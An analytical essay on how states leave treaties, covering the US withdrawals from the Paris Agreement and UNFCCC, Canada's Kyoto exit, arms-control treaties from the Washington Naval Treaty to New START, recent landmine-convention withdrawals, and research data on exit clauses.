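### A lock-in that ran out too early

The three-year lock-in did not delay the second US exit because Biden had rejoined at the start of his term, so the three years ended in February 2024, while he was still president. Trump faced only the one-year notice period. He ordered the exit on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, and the United Nations received the notice a week later.

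The agreement entered into force in 2016, four days before the election that Trump won, so almost the whole lock-in fell within his first term. The protection therefore depends heavily on when in the electoral cycle a country joins. The shortest route out under the agreement's own clause takes slightly more than four years from the day a state joins. A president who joined in the last month of a term would keep the country in throughout the next one, unless the successor left the UNFCCC. Biden joined on his first day in office, so the lock-in fell almost entirely within his own term, when it was not needed.

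The table assumes that a returning state begins a new three-year lock-in. The second American exit does not settle whether it does, because by January 2025 more than three years had passed since each American entry. But the depositary's notice, the United Nations' *United States of America* (2025), refers to the American acceptance of January 2021 rather than the one of 2016, which suggests that the later date counts.

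A notice period cannot force a government to keep participating in a treaty, and during its notice year the United States behaved much as if it had already left. It skipped COP30, the 2025 round of the annual UN climate conference, and did not submit its mandatory emissions report. Just Security's *Legal and Practical Implications of the U.S. Withdrawal from the U.N. Framework* describes it as a non-party in practice by then, so the formal change in January 2026 might make no discernible difference.

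### Leaving the parent treaty

On 7 January 2026 Trump signed a memorandum directing the United States to withdraw from 66 international organisations and treaties (WRI, *The United States Withdraws from the UNFCCC*, 2026), including the UNFCCC. The memorandum had no effect under the treaty, although many reports described it as the withdrawal itself. Just Security pointed out that it defined withdrawal from UN bodies as "ceasing participation in or funding to" them, which a government can do without giving notice.

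The United States gave formal notice of its withdrawal from the UNFCCC seven weeks later, on 27 February 2026, with effect from 27 February 2027, according to the United Nations' *United States of America* (2026). Until then it remains a party and can revoke its notice. EconoTimes' *U.S. Democrats Press for Paris Agreement Return at COP31* (2026) reported in mid-November that 18 members of the House of Representatives had gone to that month's climate conference in Turkey to press for renewed cooperation, but they could not change their country's status.

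Leaving the UNFCCC gains the United States little, because it was already out of the Paris Agreement by then and the UNFCCC sets no binding limit on its emissions. The main practical effect is that a future government would need longer to return. Under Article 20 of the Paris Agreement, only parties to the UNFCCC may join, so that government would have to rejoin the UNFCCC and wait 90 days, then join the Paris Agreement and wait another 30. If it started on 20 January 2029, it could be back in both by about 20 May, whereas Biden needed 30 days to rejoin the Paris Agreement.

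An extra three months would hardly deter a country from rejoining. American law is a harder obstacle, and some supporters of leaving the UNFCCC wanted to leave for that reason. Before the 2024 election, E&E News reported on a plan by Trump's allies to withdraw the United States from the UNFCCC so that a later president might need the Senate's approval to rejoin. Mandy Gunasekara, a former official who helped write the conservative policy programme Project 2025, recommended the idea for a president seeking "a more permanent response".

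### Would the Senate have to vote again?

Under the US Constitution, the president makes treaties with the consent of two-thirds of the senators present. The Senate consented to the UNFCCC in 1992 without opposition. Obama and Biden joined the Paris Agreement without asking for a Senate vote, and Associated Press' *Experts say Trump pullout from UN climate fighting will hurt world* (2026) explains that they relied on the UNFCCC to justify this. If a future president's authority to rejoin the UNFCCC were in doubt, their authority to rejoin the Paris Agreement would be too.

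The US Constitution does not specify who may withdraw the country from a treaty. When President Carter ended a defence treaty with Taiwan, Senator Barry Goldwater sued, and in 1979 the Supreme Court declined to decide the question. A court similarly dismissed a challenge to President George W. Bush's withdrawal from the missile-defence treaty with Russia. *Can a President Unilaterally Withdraw—and Rejoin—the UN Climate Treaty?* (Nevitt and Patel, 2026) concludes that a president can in practice withdraw unilaterally, since Congress has not objected and courts are unlikely to intervene.

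Harold Koh, a former legal adviser to the State Department, disagrees. Under his "mirror image rule", leaving a treaty requires the same kind of approval as joining it, so an exit from the UNFCCC would need approval from Congress or two-thirds of the Senate. No court has adopted the rule. Anyone who sued would also have to show a particular injury, which Koh acknowledged in Schonhardt (2026), *Trump erased the Senate's 1992 vote on a climate treaty*, is hard to do because climate change harms everybody.

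Returning raises a separate problem, which is whether the consent of 1992 still counts. Galbraith (2020), in *Rejoining Treaties*, argues that it does unless the Senate's resolution or a later law provides otherwise. Her reasons are that

- Senate resolutions rarely contain anything that would limit them to a single period of membership;
- presidents already rely on old resolutions, sometimes ratifying a treaty years after the Senate has consented;
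- otherwise one president, by leaving, could erase a decision of the Senate.

She also cites the American return to UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, in 2003. Bush apparently relied on the law that had authorised the original membership. The precedent is helpful but not exact, because UNESCO membership rested on an ordinary law rather than the Senate's consent to a treaty.

Curtis Bradley, a law professor at the University of Chicago, thinks the Senate would have to vote again before the United States could rejoin. With all 100 senators present, approval would take 67 votes, and very few contested treaties get that many. Galbraith found that from 2001 to 2010 the Senate approved only one treaty that any senator was recorded as voting against. If Bradley is right, a president can leave without the Senate but needs its approval to return, so each exit is much harder to reverse than the membership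 it ended.

Galbraith's argument looks stronger, though it is untested. Courts have tended to stay out of such disputes, which would help a president who wanted to return as much as it has helped those who left. Nevitt and Patel note that Congress could close this route by passing a law that revoked the 1992 consent. Other governments would have to decide how far to trust an American return while lawsuits were pending and another election was at most four years away.

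### Canada leaves before the count

Canada's exit from the Kyoto Protocol shows how a notice period can fail when a treaty measures compliance only at the end of several years. Kyoto gave most industrial countries a limit on their total emissions for 2008 to 2012. Canada had promised to average 6 per cent below its 1990 level. Its official baseline was about 594 million tonnes a year of carbon dioxide equivalent, a unit that puts all greenhouse gases on one scale. Its allowance for the five years was therefore 594 × 0.94 × 5, or about 2,790 million tonnes.

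Canada emitted roughly 700 million tonnes of greenhouse gases a year, or 3,500 million over Kyoto's five-year commitment period. It was therefore on course to exceed its allowance by about 700 million tonnes, or a quarter. It could have covered the excess by buying credits from other countries.

Canada's environment minister, Peter Kent, announced the withdrawal on 12 December 2011, a day after that year's climate conference ended. He said complying would cost 14 billion Canadian dollars, or about 1,600 dollars per family, and argued that Kyoto could not work without binding limits on the United States and China. His estimate implies a price of about 20 dollars a tonne. By the end of 2012, UN carbon credits had fallen below one euro a tonne, so Canada might have complied for far less, although buying that many credits would have pushed the price up.

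The United Nations received Canada's withdrawal notice on 15 December 2011. If Canada had sent it in January 2012, the withdrawal would have taken effect after the five-year commitment period ended, and Canada would still have been a party when its target fell due. Canada was a party for all but the last sixteen days of the period, and the compliance committee never ruled on its total emissions.

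Under the general law of treaties, a state that leaves a treaty keeps the obligations it has already incurred. One could argue that Canada had incurred nearly all of its Kyoto obligation, because its emissions had been far too high for almost five years. The opposing argument is that a limit on a five-year total cannot be broken before the five years are over, and that countries had extra time after 2012 to buy credits. No tribunal decided the question. If the limits had been yearly, Canada would already have breached several of them when it left, and leaving would not have erased those breaches.

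The penalty Canada avoided by withdrawing was a weak deterrent. A country that exceeded its limit had to make up the excess in the next period, plus a further 30 per cent. For Canada, this would have come to about 920 million tonnes. But countries had to agree to new targets for that period, and Canada had already said it would not accept one. Japan and Russia also refused new targets but stayed in the protocol. They had no binding limit after 2012 and avoided the criticism that Canada received for withdrawing.

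Canada's exit also faced a constitutional challenge. Daniel Turp, a law professor and former member of parliament, argued that the government needed parliament's approval to leave Kyoto because parliament had passed a law to implement it. The Federal Court rejected this argument in 2012 and left the decision with the government.

### What a state still owes

A state that leaves the Paris Agreement must still file the reports that fell due while it was a party. The United States left without filing its 2025 emissions report. The UNFCCC also requires annual emissions reports, so the United States must keep filing them until February 2027. The Paris Agreement also requires each party to report every two years on progress towards its target. The next of these reports is due at the end of 2026, eleven months after the United States left, so it does not have to file that one.

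The United States' emissions targets lapse when it leaves the agreement. The Biden administration had promised to cut emissions from 2005 levels by 50 to 52 per cent by 2030 and by 61 to 66 per cent by 2035. The United States has stopped trying to meet these targets, but it will not be in breach of them because both dates fall after its exit.

A country that withdraws still owes very little of the money. The United States usually pays 22 per cent of the UNFCCC secretariat's budget, which was $96.5 million for 2024 and 2025 according to Terra Daily, so its share was about $21 million. The parties describe the scale of contributions as indicative, so it is doubtful that anyone could enforce it. The much larger sums for poorer countries are mostly voluntary pledges. Both treaties oblige rich countries as a group to provide finance, but neither sets an amount for any one country.

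Under customary law, states outside the climate treaties must still act with due diligence to prevent significant harm to the climate, and must cooperate with other states to that end. The International Court of Justice held this unanimously in *Obligations of States in respect of Climate Change*, an advisory opinion of 23 July 2025 requested by the UN General Assembly. A state that fails to act on emissions, for instance by subsidising fossil fuels, may be committing a wrongful act, and it may owe compensation if the claimant can show a sufficiently direct link between that act and the damage.

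The Court also said that a state outside the treaties may meet its customary duties by cooperating with the parties in an equivalent way. If it does not, it has the full burden of showing that its policies satisfy customary law. A country that has left the Paris Agreement, stopped attending the conferences and promoted coal would find this hard to show.

Enforcing these duties would be harder still. Advisory opinions do not bind states, and the United States withdrew its general consent to the Court's jurisdiction in the 1980s, so another country could not easily sue it there. Unlike the treaties, customary law sets no reporting dates or numerical targets and provides no regular meetings where other states can ask about them. Courts in other countries may still use the opinion, and it undermines any claim that a state can escape all responsibility for its emissions by leaving a treaty.

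### The tenth of a degree

The most common estimate is that the American exit will add 0.1°C of warming by 2100. This figure comes mainly from the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP), which each year compares a future in which countries keep their pledges with one in which they only continue their current policies.

UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025, Key Messages* (2025) projected warming of 2.3 to 2.5°C if countries fully implemented their pledges and 2.8°C under current policies. UNEP warned that the American exit would cancel about 0.1°C of the improvement since the year before. UNEP's 2026 report projected 2.6°C with pledges. According to the Associated Press article *US is a big reason for the world losing ground in fight* (2026), this was about 0.1°C worse than a year earlier, and UNEP attributed the change to the exit and to revised estimates of past emissions.

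According to Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026), UNEP's analysts arrived at the 0.1°C by replacing the American pledge in the global total with a projection of American emissions under current policies. The figure therefore reflects the gap between what Biden promised and what the country is now likely to do. Attributing all of it to the exit assumes that the United States would have kept its pledge if it had stayed, which its conduct in 2025 makes hard to believe. The 0.1°C is better read as an upper limit on the exit's direct effect on warming through American emissions.

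UNEP's projection of warming under current policies supports this reading, since it was 2.8°C both in 2025, before the exit took effect, and in 2026. Removing the American pledge made the gap between pledges and policies look smaller, though hardly any government had brought its policies closer to its pledge.

Climate Action Tracker, a research group that rates governments' climate plans, also arrived at 0.1°C. Common Dreams reports that its warming projection for pledges and binding long-term targets rose from 2.1 to 2.2°C in 2025, mainly because of the American decision. But the group's *Little change in warming outlook for four years* (2025) shows that the projection based only on 2030 and 2035 targets stayed at 2.6°C. The increase therefore probably comes largely from removing the American long-term target, which was decades away. The group's projection under existing policies fell by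 0.1°C, mostly because it changed its method.

News reports often dropped these distinctions. The Brussels Times' *US leaves Paris climate agreement again, despite being world's 2nd largest emitter* (2026) reported that the withdrawal would add 0.1°C to global warming. PBS's *Climate fighting efforts have barely moved the needle UN report finds* attributed UNEP's 0.1°C to Trump's domestic policies. Inside Climate News' *New UN Report Warns of Lagging Climate Action* attributed it to both the exit and those policies, which is the most accurate description because the calculation cannot separate their effects. The 0.1°C is also small compared with the overall uncertainty. Climate Resource's *One year on* (2026), published on the day of the exit, gives a range of 2.5 to 2.9°C for current policies alone.

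American emissions rose sharply in 2025, by 133 million tonnes, which was 70 per cent of the combined increase in all the countries whose emissions grew but only about 0.2 per cent of the world total. The United States was a party to the Paris Agreement for the whole of that year, so its legal departure cannot have caused the rise. UNEP attributes it to growing demand for electricity and a recovery in coal power. Scripps News' *UN report calls out US emissions* (2026) lists policies that also pushed emissions up, all of which the administration could have adopted without leaving any treaty: it ordered coal plants to stay open, loosened fuel-efficiency standards for vehicles and ended tax credits for wind and solar power.

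The United States also made most of its cuts to climate finance before the exit. The Biden administration said it had provided more than $11 billion in climate finance to poorer countries in 2024. Early in 2025 the new administration cancelled about $4 billion in outstanding pledges to the Green Climate Fund and began closing the agency that ran most American foreign aid. In January 2026 it left the fund. After earlier American cuts, other governments and Bloomberg Philanthropies covered part of the UNFCCC's budget, but private donors are unlikely to replace billions of dollars a year.

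### Did other states follow?

No country besides the United States has left the Paris Agreement, as Resources, a magazine on environmental economics, noted early in 2026. The Brussels Times pointed out that even Argentina had stayed, although its president, Javier Milei, is close to Trump. Iran, Libya and Yemen are also outside the agreement, but they never ratified it.

Trade may be part of the reason governments stay in the Paris Agreement. In 2018 the European Commission announced that the EU would not sign trade agreements with countries that had not ratified it, according to Harvard's Environmental and Energy Law Program. The EU later negotiated a trade agreement with Mercosur, a South American bloc that includes Argentina, that allows the EU to suspend trade benefits if a member leaves the Paris Agreement. Staying is also easy for a government that dislikes the agreement, since it can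 set itself a weak target.

That makes formal departures a poor measure of the exit's influence. A government could respond to the American decision by staying in the agreement but weakening its plans, which economists would call free-riding. Climate Action Tracker found in late 2025 that almost none of the 40 governments it follows had strengthened their targets for 2030. But its overall projections had barely improved for four years, some of them while the United States was a committed member, so the exit can hardly be the main cause of the lack of progress.

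Luke Kemp, a climate researcher, argued in 2017 that the other members are better off without a hostile one, and told E&E News that leaving would give an obstructive American government "one less way to ruin international cooperation". The UNFCCC's members make decisions by consensus, so a party that attends in order to block them can do real damage. Kemp also warned that if a superpower left the basic climate treaty, other governments might conclude that climate action was over. UN Climate Change's *Step back from climate cooperation will hurt U.S. economy* (2026) reports that at COP30, which the United States did not attend, the other 194 countries declared that the Paris Agreement was working and resolved to go further. The declaration did not commit any of them to a stricter target.

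## Other arms-control treaties that ended or lost members

The NPT stayed in force after North Korea left, and the Paris Agreement has stayed in force after two American departures. Treaties that limit the weapons of a few rival powers are more fragile, because each party accepts its limits in return for limits on the others. Four such treaties, on warships, missile defences, intermediate-range missiles and long-range nuclear weapons, have ended. The bans on landmines and cluster munitions have more than a hundred parties each, and both remain in force although several states bordering Russia have left them since 2025.

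### The Washington Naval Treaty: one notice ends it for all

The United States, Britain, France, Italy and Japan signed the Washington Naval Treaty on 6 February 1922 to stop a race to build battleships. It limited new battleships to 35,000 tons and 16-inch guns and capped each country's total tonnage. Japan's cap was three-fifths of the cap for the United States or Britain.

Article XXIII of the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 (text from ibiblio, an online library) kept the treaty in force until at least 31 December 1936. Any party could end it for all five, on that date or later, by giving two years' notice, and did not have to give a reason. The parties then had to hold a conference within a year of the notice. Before that date, a party that thought changed circumstances had harmed its naval security could only call a conference to amend the treaty, although a party at war could suspend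 most of its obligations.

A party to the Washington Naval Treaty could give notice before the minimum term was over, and Japan did so on 29 December 1934. The treaty therefore ended on the earliest possible date, less than fifteen years after the five powers signed it. Finke mistakenly writes in his appendix that parties could give notice only after a minimum of about fourteen years, and that Japan did so at the end of a "24-year period".

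Japan objected to its smaller share. Saito, its ambassador in Washington, wrote in *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State* that his government wanted to scrap the ratio and abolish or sharply limit "aggressive war vessels". Japan had asked the other powers to give notice jointly, but none agreed. Saito added that Japan had "no intention whatever to proceed to naval aggrandisement".

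Japan was already planning ships far above the limit. According to Navypedia, a warship reference site, it drew up 24 designs for a new battleship in 1934 and 1935, ranging from 49,000 to 68,000 tons. The designs did not breach the treaty, which limited the ships a country built or acquired. According to NavWeaps, a naval history site, the American naval attaché in Tokyo reported in 1936 on secret testimony in which Japan's navy minister looked forward to "freedom of action" in the "coming no-treaty period". Japan laid down the Yamato, which had guns of about 18 inches, in 1937. MaSS, a Dutch maritime-heritage site, calls it the largest battleship ever built.

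The notice period gave the other powers time to react. In the State Department's *Statement by the Secretary of State, December 29, 1934*, Cordell Hull pointed out that the treaty would bind everyone for two more years and offered to negotiate. A conference opened in London in December 1935, but Japan walked out the next month. The United States, Britain and France then signed a new treaty without Japan. The old treaty ended on 31 December 1936, and Britain laid down two battleships the next day. The new treaty had a fixed end date of 31 December 1942, according to the text held by the National Library of New Zealand. It also had escape clauses in case a country outside the treaty built bigger ships, and in 1938 the parties used one to raise the battleship limit to 45,000 tons.

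### The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty: an exit with no breach alleged

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 barred the United States and the Soviet Union from building nationwide defences against long-range missiles. The two governments expected that if one side built such defences, the other would build more missiles to get through them. Article XV made the treaty's duration unlimited but allowed withdrawal on six months' notice under a supreme-interests clause. According to the American Society of International Law's *Proposed Missile Defenses and the ABM Treaty*, each party could apparently judge its own reasons for withdrawing, as under the NPT.

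The United States gave notice on 13 December 2001 that it would leave the ABM Treaty, without accusing Russia of anything. The diplomatic notes, reprinted in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Withdrawal From the ABM Treaty*, described relations with Russia as cooperative. They cited as "extraordinary events" that other states and groups had acquired or were seeking weapons of mass destruction, and that several states were developing long-range missiles. These were long-running trends rather than events. They also concerned countries outside the treaty, so Russia could not have resolved the American complaint by changing its own conduct.

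President Vladimir Putin did not dispute the United States' right to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. In *Russian President Vladimir Putin’s response to the U.S. decision to withdraw* (2001), he called the decision a mistake but said it did not threaten Russia, which had the means to penetrate missile defences.

The United States waited the full six-month notice period, and the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty ended on 13 June 2002. *U.S. Withdraws From ABM Treaty; Global Response Muted* (Boese, 2002) reports that officials broke ground two days later for interceptor silos at Fort Greely in Alaska. The treaty would have allowed the site if it had been strictly for testing, but the Pentagon said it could also use the interceptors in an emergency. The first interceptor was in its silo by July 2004.

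Russia's immediate response was mostly symbolic. On 14 June it declared that it was no longer bound by START II, a 1993 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons that had never entered into force. The two presidents had already signed a replacement in May, which would limit each side to fewer than 2,200 deployed warheads by the end of 2012 (Boese, 2002, *Russia Declares Itself No Longer Bound by START II*). This treaty omitted START II's ban on land-based missiles with several warheads each, and Russia later deployed a new missile of that kind.

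Ahlström found that neither the American withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty nor North Korea's exit from the Non-Proliferation Treaty had harmed the state that left, and worried that this might make later exits easier. That was a fair description of the first two years after the American withdrawal, but some effects took longer. In 2018 Putin presented several new nuclear weapons, including a nuclear-powered cruise missile, as Russia's response to it. Russia might have built them anyway, so it is hard to say how much the withdrawal harmed the United States.

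### The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty: notice and suspension on the same day

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 eliminated American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Its exit clause was nearly identical to the ABM Treaty's and also required six months' notice. In this case the United States did allege a breach, saying that Russia had tested and deployed a forbidden cruise missile, the 9M729. Russia denied the allegation.

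In December 2018 the United States declared Russia in material breach of the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty and gave it sixty days to comply. On 2 February 2019 the United States gave notice of withdrawal and immediately suspended its own obligations. *United States Initiates Withdrawal from Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* (2019), a note published by the American Society of International Law, quotes the State Department as basing the suspension on customary international law. The United States is not a party to the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, so it could not rely directly on Article 60, which allows suspension in response to a material breach.

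Russia suspended its participation the same day. The treaty formally lasted until 2 August 2019, when the six-month notice period ended. That period should have restrained both governments, but because of the alleged breach, neither considered itself bound.

In its notice, the United States said the INF Treaty would end unless Russia destroyed all its 9M729 missiles and their launchers within six months. The White House (2019) said that nearly six years of diplomacy and more than thirty meetings had already failed. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Withdraws from INF Treaty; Missile Tests to Begin This Month* (2019), neither side made a serious effort to save the treaty after President Trump announced in October 2018 that he would end it.

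The United States might have left the INF Treaty even if Russia had fully complied with it. Both governments disliked being barred from missiles that China was free to build. More than a decade earlier, Russia had proposed bringing other nuclear powers into the treaty. Trump's officials were also open to a wider agreement, but China refused.

The missiles could reach Europe, but most European governments had no formal say because they were not parties to the treaty. The German chancellor, Angela Merkel, complained that the United States and Russia had cancelled a treaty "essentially designed for Europe".

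The United States tested a formerly banned type of cruise missile on 18 August 2019, sixteen days after the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty ended. Putin had offered not to deploy such missiles in any region until American ones arrived there. Liang (2025), in *Russia Cancels Intermediate-Range Missile Moratorium*, writes that the United States and its allies rejected the offer, saying Russia had already deployed the 9M729 missile. In 2020 Putin suggested mutual inspections to check for it in Kaliningrad, a Russian territory on the Baltic. The United States showed some interest in talks on missile limits in the winter of 2021–22, but broke off its wider nuclear talks with Russia after the invasion of Ukraine.

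Russia ended this restraint on 4 August 2025, citing deployments of American launchers, including the Typhon system in the Philippines and Australia. A public statement was enough because a unilateral promise has no notice period unless the government making it includes one. Russia had already fired a new intermediate-range missile, the Oreshnik, at Ukraine in November 2024, and Putin had announced its serial production on 1 August 2025.

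### New START: suspended, then expired

New START, signed in 2010, was the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. It limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. It entered into force on 5 February 2011 for ten years and could be extended by up to five. In 2021 the two governments extended it by the full five years. Either could leave earlier under a supreme-interests clause with three months' notice.

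In February 2023 Putin announced that Russia was suspending its participation rather than using that clause to withdraw. He said Russia could not let Americans inspect its nuclear sites while the United States and its allies were working against it in Ukraine (Los Angeles Times, *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed*, 2026). The treaty had no clause on suspension, and the United States called the step legally invalid. Russia also accused the United States of failing to comply. A material breach could have justified suspension under general treaty law, but no court or other neutral body ruled on whether one had occurred.

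Unlike withdrawal, suspension let Russia drop part of the treaty. Russia ended data exchanges and inspections, though inspections had already stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. It said it would keep to the numerical limits, and the United States said the same. The United States responded by withholding its own data, so both governments had to rely on satellites and other intelligence to check the limits.

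New START expired on 5 February 2026, so neither party had to cite an extraordinary event to end it. Its terms did not allow another extension. Putin had offered to keep the limits for another year if the United States did too, but Trump wanted a new treaty that included China. According to Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026), the American official responsible for arms control said that an extension would not have been beneficial even if it had been legal. The day after the treaty expired, the Kremlin said the two sides had agreed to start talks quickly, but it rejected extending the limits informally.

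Those talks had produced nothing by the autumn, and no new limits were in force by 16 November. Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reported in August that the two governments were not discussing the subject. DeCamp's *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’* (2026) quotes the Kremlin spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, predicting "very lengthy, meticulous, and expert-level negotiations". In October Trump said he was ready to discuss nuclear disarmament with Putin and China's president, Xi Jinping, at a summit in November, according to a Vietnamese report, An ninh Thủ đô's *Nga cảnh báo khoảng trống nguy hiểm trong kiểm soát vũ khí* (2026). On 16 November RIA Novosti's *В США допустили появление нового договора об ограничении вооружений* (2026) reported that the American ambassador to NATO thought a treaty among all the nuclear powers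 was possible.

A fixed term lets a country leave a treaty without inventing a crisis. But New START expired while the United States and Russia each still had roughly 4,000 nuclear warheads, and its expiry date did not depend on whether the limits were still needed. If the drafters had kept the limits in force until a replacement was ready, either country could still have left on three months' notice, but it would have had to do so openly.

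### Landmines and cluster munitions

*Walkouts on global disarmament treaties* (BSS, 2025), an AFP report from March 2025, counts only five formal withdrawals from multilateral arms treaties in the eighty years since the United Nations was founded, three of them by Russia since 2021. The count excludes North Korea and seems to include Russia's revocation of its ratification of the 1996 nuclear test ban treaty, which has never entered into force. Five more states gave notice of withdrawal within the next six months.

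Lithuania began the series of withdrawals when it announced on 6 September 2024 that it was leaving the Convention on Cluster Munitions, which bans weapons that scatter small bombs over a wide area. It cited "evolving regional security dynamics" and said it needed every available means of defence. The withdrawal took effect six months later, on 6 March 2025, leaving 111 parties.

Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania gave notice in June 2025 that they were leaving the 1997 convention banning anti-personnel landmines. Finland followed in July and Poland in August. All five border Russia and cited the threat from it as their reason. They could not accuse Russia of a breach, because it has never joined the convention. Each withdrawal took effect after six months' notice, the last in February 2026. The convention still has more than 160 parties, including Norway, which also borders Russia.

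Both conventions have unlimited duration and require a leaving state to explain its reasons fully to the other parties, the depositary and the Security Council. If that state is in an armed conflict when its six months' notice ends, it remains bound until the conflict ends. The nuclear ban treaty later copied this armed-conflict rule. The earlier Washington treaty, by contrast, let a party at war suspend its limits.

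The rule may have encouraged the five states to leave early. A government that gave notice only after an invasion would be bound by the ban for the whole war, so it had to decide in peacetime. A longer notice period would have the same effect, since a state would need to foresee the danger sooner. A treaty designed to stop states from leaving in an emergency may therefore lose members when they expect one.

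Ukraine, a party since 2005, was already at war and could not use the exit clause in time. President Volodymyr Zelensky signed a decree on withdrawal in June 2025, but in July Ukraine told the depositary that it was suspending the convention instead. Several other parties objected that the convention does not permit suspension.

The objection is well founded in law. Ukraine cannot rely on a breach, because Russia is not a party. An argument based on changed circumstances would probably fail too, because the rule on armed conflict shows that the parties foresaw that a member might be at war. Ukraine's practical case is stronger, because it faces an invader that uses mines freely. Its allies were also unlikely to punish it. The United States, which never joined the convention, had agreed in November 2024, before the suspension, to supply Ukraine with anti-personnel mines.

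### Which treaties survived

In the table, "forbidden weapons" means whatever the treaty banned or limited.

| Case | Was the notice honoured? | Did the treaty survive? | Did forbidden weapons follow? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, Japan, 1934 | Yes, two years | No, it ended for all five parties | Yes, Japan laid down the Yamato in 1937 |
| ABM Treaty, United States, 2001 | Yes, six months | No | Yes, interceptors from 2004 |
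| INF Treaty, United States, 2019 | Formally, but both sides suspended it on the first day | No | Yes, on both sides; the United States says Russia had them before the exit |
| New START, Russia, 2023 | Russia gave no notice of withdrawal | It expired in 2026; inspections had stopped earlier | Too early to tell |
| Cluster munitions, Lithuania, 2024 | Yes, six months | Yes | No confirmed purchase |
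| Landmines, five states, 2025 | Yes, six months | Yes | Several announced plans to make or buy mines |
| Landmines, Ukraine, 2025 | Ukraine suspended instead of leaving | Yes | The United States had agreed to supply mines in 2024 |

A treaty between two states ends when either one uses its exit clause. Whether a larger treaty survives a departure depends on why the other members accepted its limits. Most parties to the landmine convention joined without waiting for Russia, China or the United States, so Finland's departure did not remove their reason for staying. The United States and Britain accepted limits on their battleships largely because Japan did too, so they had much less reason to keep those limits once Japan withdrew from the interwar naval treaties.

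The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (1990), which limited tanks, artillery and aircraft in about thirty countries, still exists in law but has stopped working. Russia left on 7 November 2023, and the NATO members announced the same day that they were suspending it. The Open Skies Treaty lets its parties fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another. The United States left on 22 November 2020 (Congressional Research Service, *Arms Control and Nonproliferation*, 2025), and Russia left a year later, objecting that the remaining members might pass their photographs to the United States. Those members can still fly over one another, but no longer over the United States or Russia, which have the largest nuclear arsenals.

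Notice periods did not prevent any of the completed withdrawals, but Japan's rivals used its notice period to negotiate a successor treaty and plan new ships. In 2002, a six-month notice period gave Russia and the United States time to sign a modest replacement for START II.

In each of these cases, the government wanted the weapon before the exit, so the exits are not evidence that leaving a treaty caused states to acquire weapons. Japan had its designs before the Washington treaty ended, the United States wanted missile defences before it left the ABM Treaty, and Russia, if the American allegation is correct, had the 9M729 while the INF Treaty was in force. The treaties may have delayed the weapons or limited their numbers, but the exits alone do not show by how much.

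### The treaties nobody left

The cases above are all treaties that a party left, suspended or allowed to expire. Leaving out treaties that no party has left makes exit clauses look more dangerous than they are. The 1963 test ban requires only three months' notice to leave, but no party has left it in more than sixty years. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 allows a state to leave on a year's notice without giving a reason, and none has. These two treaties suggest that an easy exit is not enough to break a treaty.

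A list of exits would also leave out a government that threatened to withdraw, won an amendment and stayed, even though the exit clause had helped it get what it wanted.

The cases are also few and connected. The United States or Russia was involved in most of them, Russia dropped START II because the United States had left the ABM Treaty, and the landmine withdrawals all responded to the same war. The cases illustrate how an exit can unfold, but estimating how often states leave, or whether a longer notice period makes leaving less likely, requires a sample that includes treaties no state has left.

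## What datasets and game theory show about exit clauses

States leave treaties more often than the famous cases suggest. *Exiting Treaties* (Helfer, 2005) counts 1,547 withdrawals from multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2004, about one for every 21 ratifications, the formal acts by which states join. From 1975 on, a state left some multilateral treaty every ten days on average. Such large counts include treaties that no state has left, but they are weak evidence on whether an exit clause makes states leave. Game theorists approach that question by working out what self-interested states would do under a given set of rules.

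### Helfer's count of withdrawals

Helfer built the database from the records of the United Nations and other organisations. Each withdrawal entry had to include at least the year of the treaty, the state that left, and the years in which the state gave notice and departed. The database does not record whether the treaty had met its goal by then, and rarely includes the state's motive.

By 2004, states had withdrawn from 191 of the 5,416 multilateral treaties concluded after 1945, or 3.5 per cent. Helfer infers from this small percentage that many states left the same few treaties. This is probably right, but comparing the 191 treaties with Helfer's count of 1,547 withdrawals exaggerates the pattern, because that count includes exits from treaties made as early as 1900. The 3.5 per cent is also probably too low for treaties with an exit clause, because Helfer excluded withdrawals from treaties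 without one but seems to have kept those treaties in the total.

States had left 14 per cent of the treaties concluded from 1945 to 1949 and a steadily smaller share of later ones. Helfer suggests that treaties may have a "shelf life". A simpler explanation is that states had more than fifty years to leave the oldest treaties and less than five to leave the newest.

Many of the withdrawals were also routine. For example, a state that ratifies a revised labour convention may automatically leave the old one, even though its commitments hardly change. Helfer left out threats to withdraw and notices that states cancelled before they took effect.

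### How drafters write exit clauses

*Exit, No Exit* (Koremenos and Nau, 2010) used a random sample of 142 agreements from the United Nations' published treaties. Helfer reports that 60 per cent had an exit clause. Human-rights agreements almost always had one, but more than half of the security agreements did not, so the NPT and the BWC, which both have one, are less typical of their field than they look. Most of the sampled agreements were between two states, however. An earlier survey of treaties registered between 1967 and 1971 found exit clauses in nearly 90 per cent, so the figure depends heavily on the sample.

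Notice periods are most often twelve or six months. Twelve months is also the default in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties for treaties without an exit clause, but *Exit Clauses* (Huysmans and Crombez 2016) notes that more than half of the agreements in a sample by Koremenos departed from that default. The NPT and the BWC require three months' notice, which is shorter than either of the common periods.

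Koremenos, a political scientist, argues that states fit notice periods and lock-ins to the problem they are trying to solve. Treaties tend to have longer notice periods when each state would gain by cheating while the others comply, and longer lock-ins when states worry that a government will later regret its promise, according to Helfer (2019) in *Taking Stock of Three Generations of Research on Treaty Exit*. The Paris Agreement fits this pattern quite well, but the NPT doesn't, because a state can gain a great deal by cheating on it and yet may leave after three months' notice.

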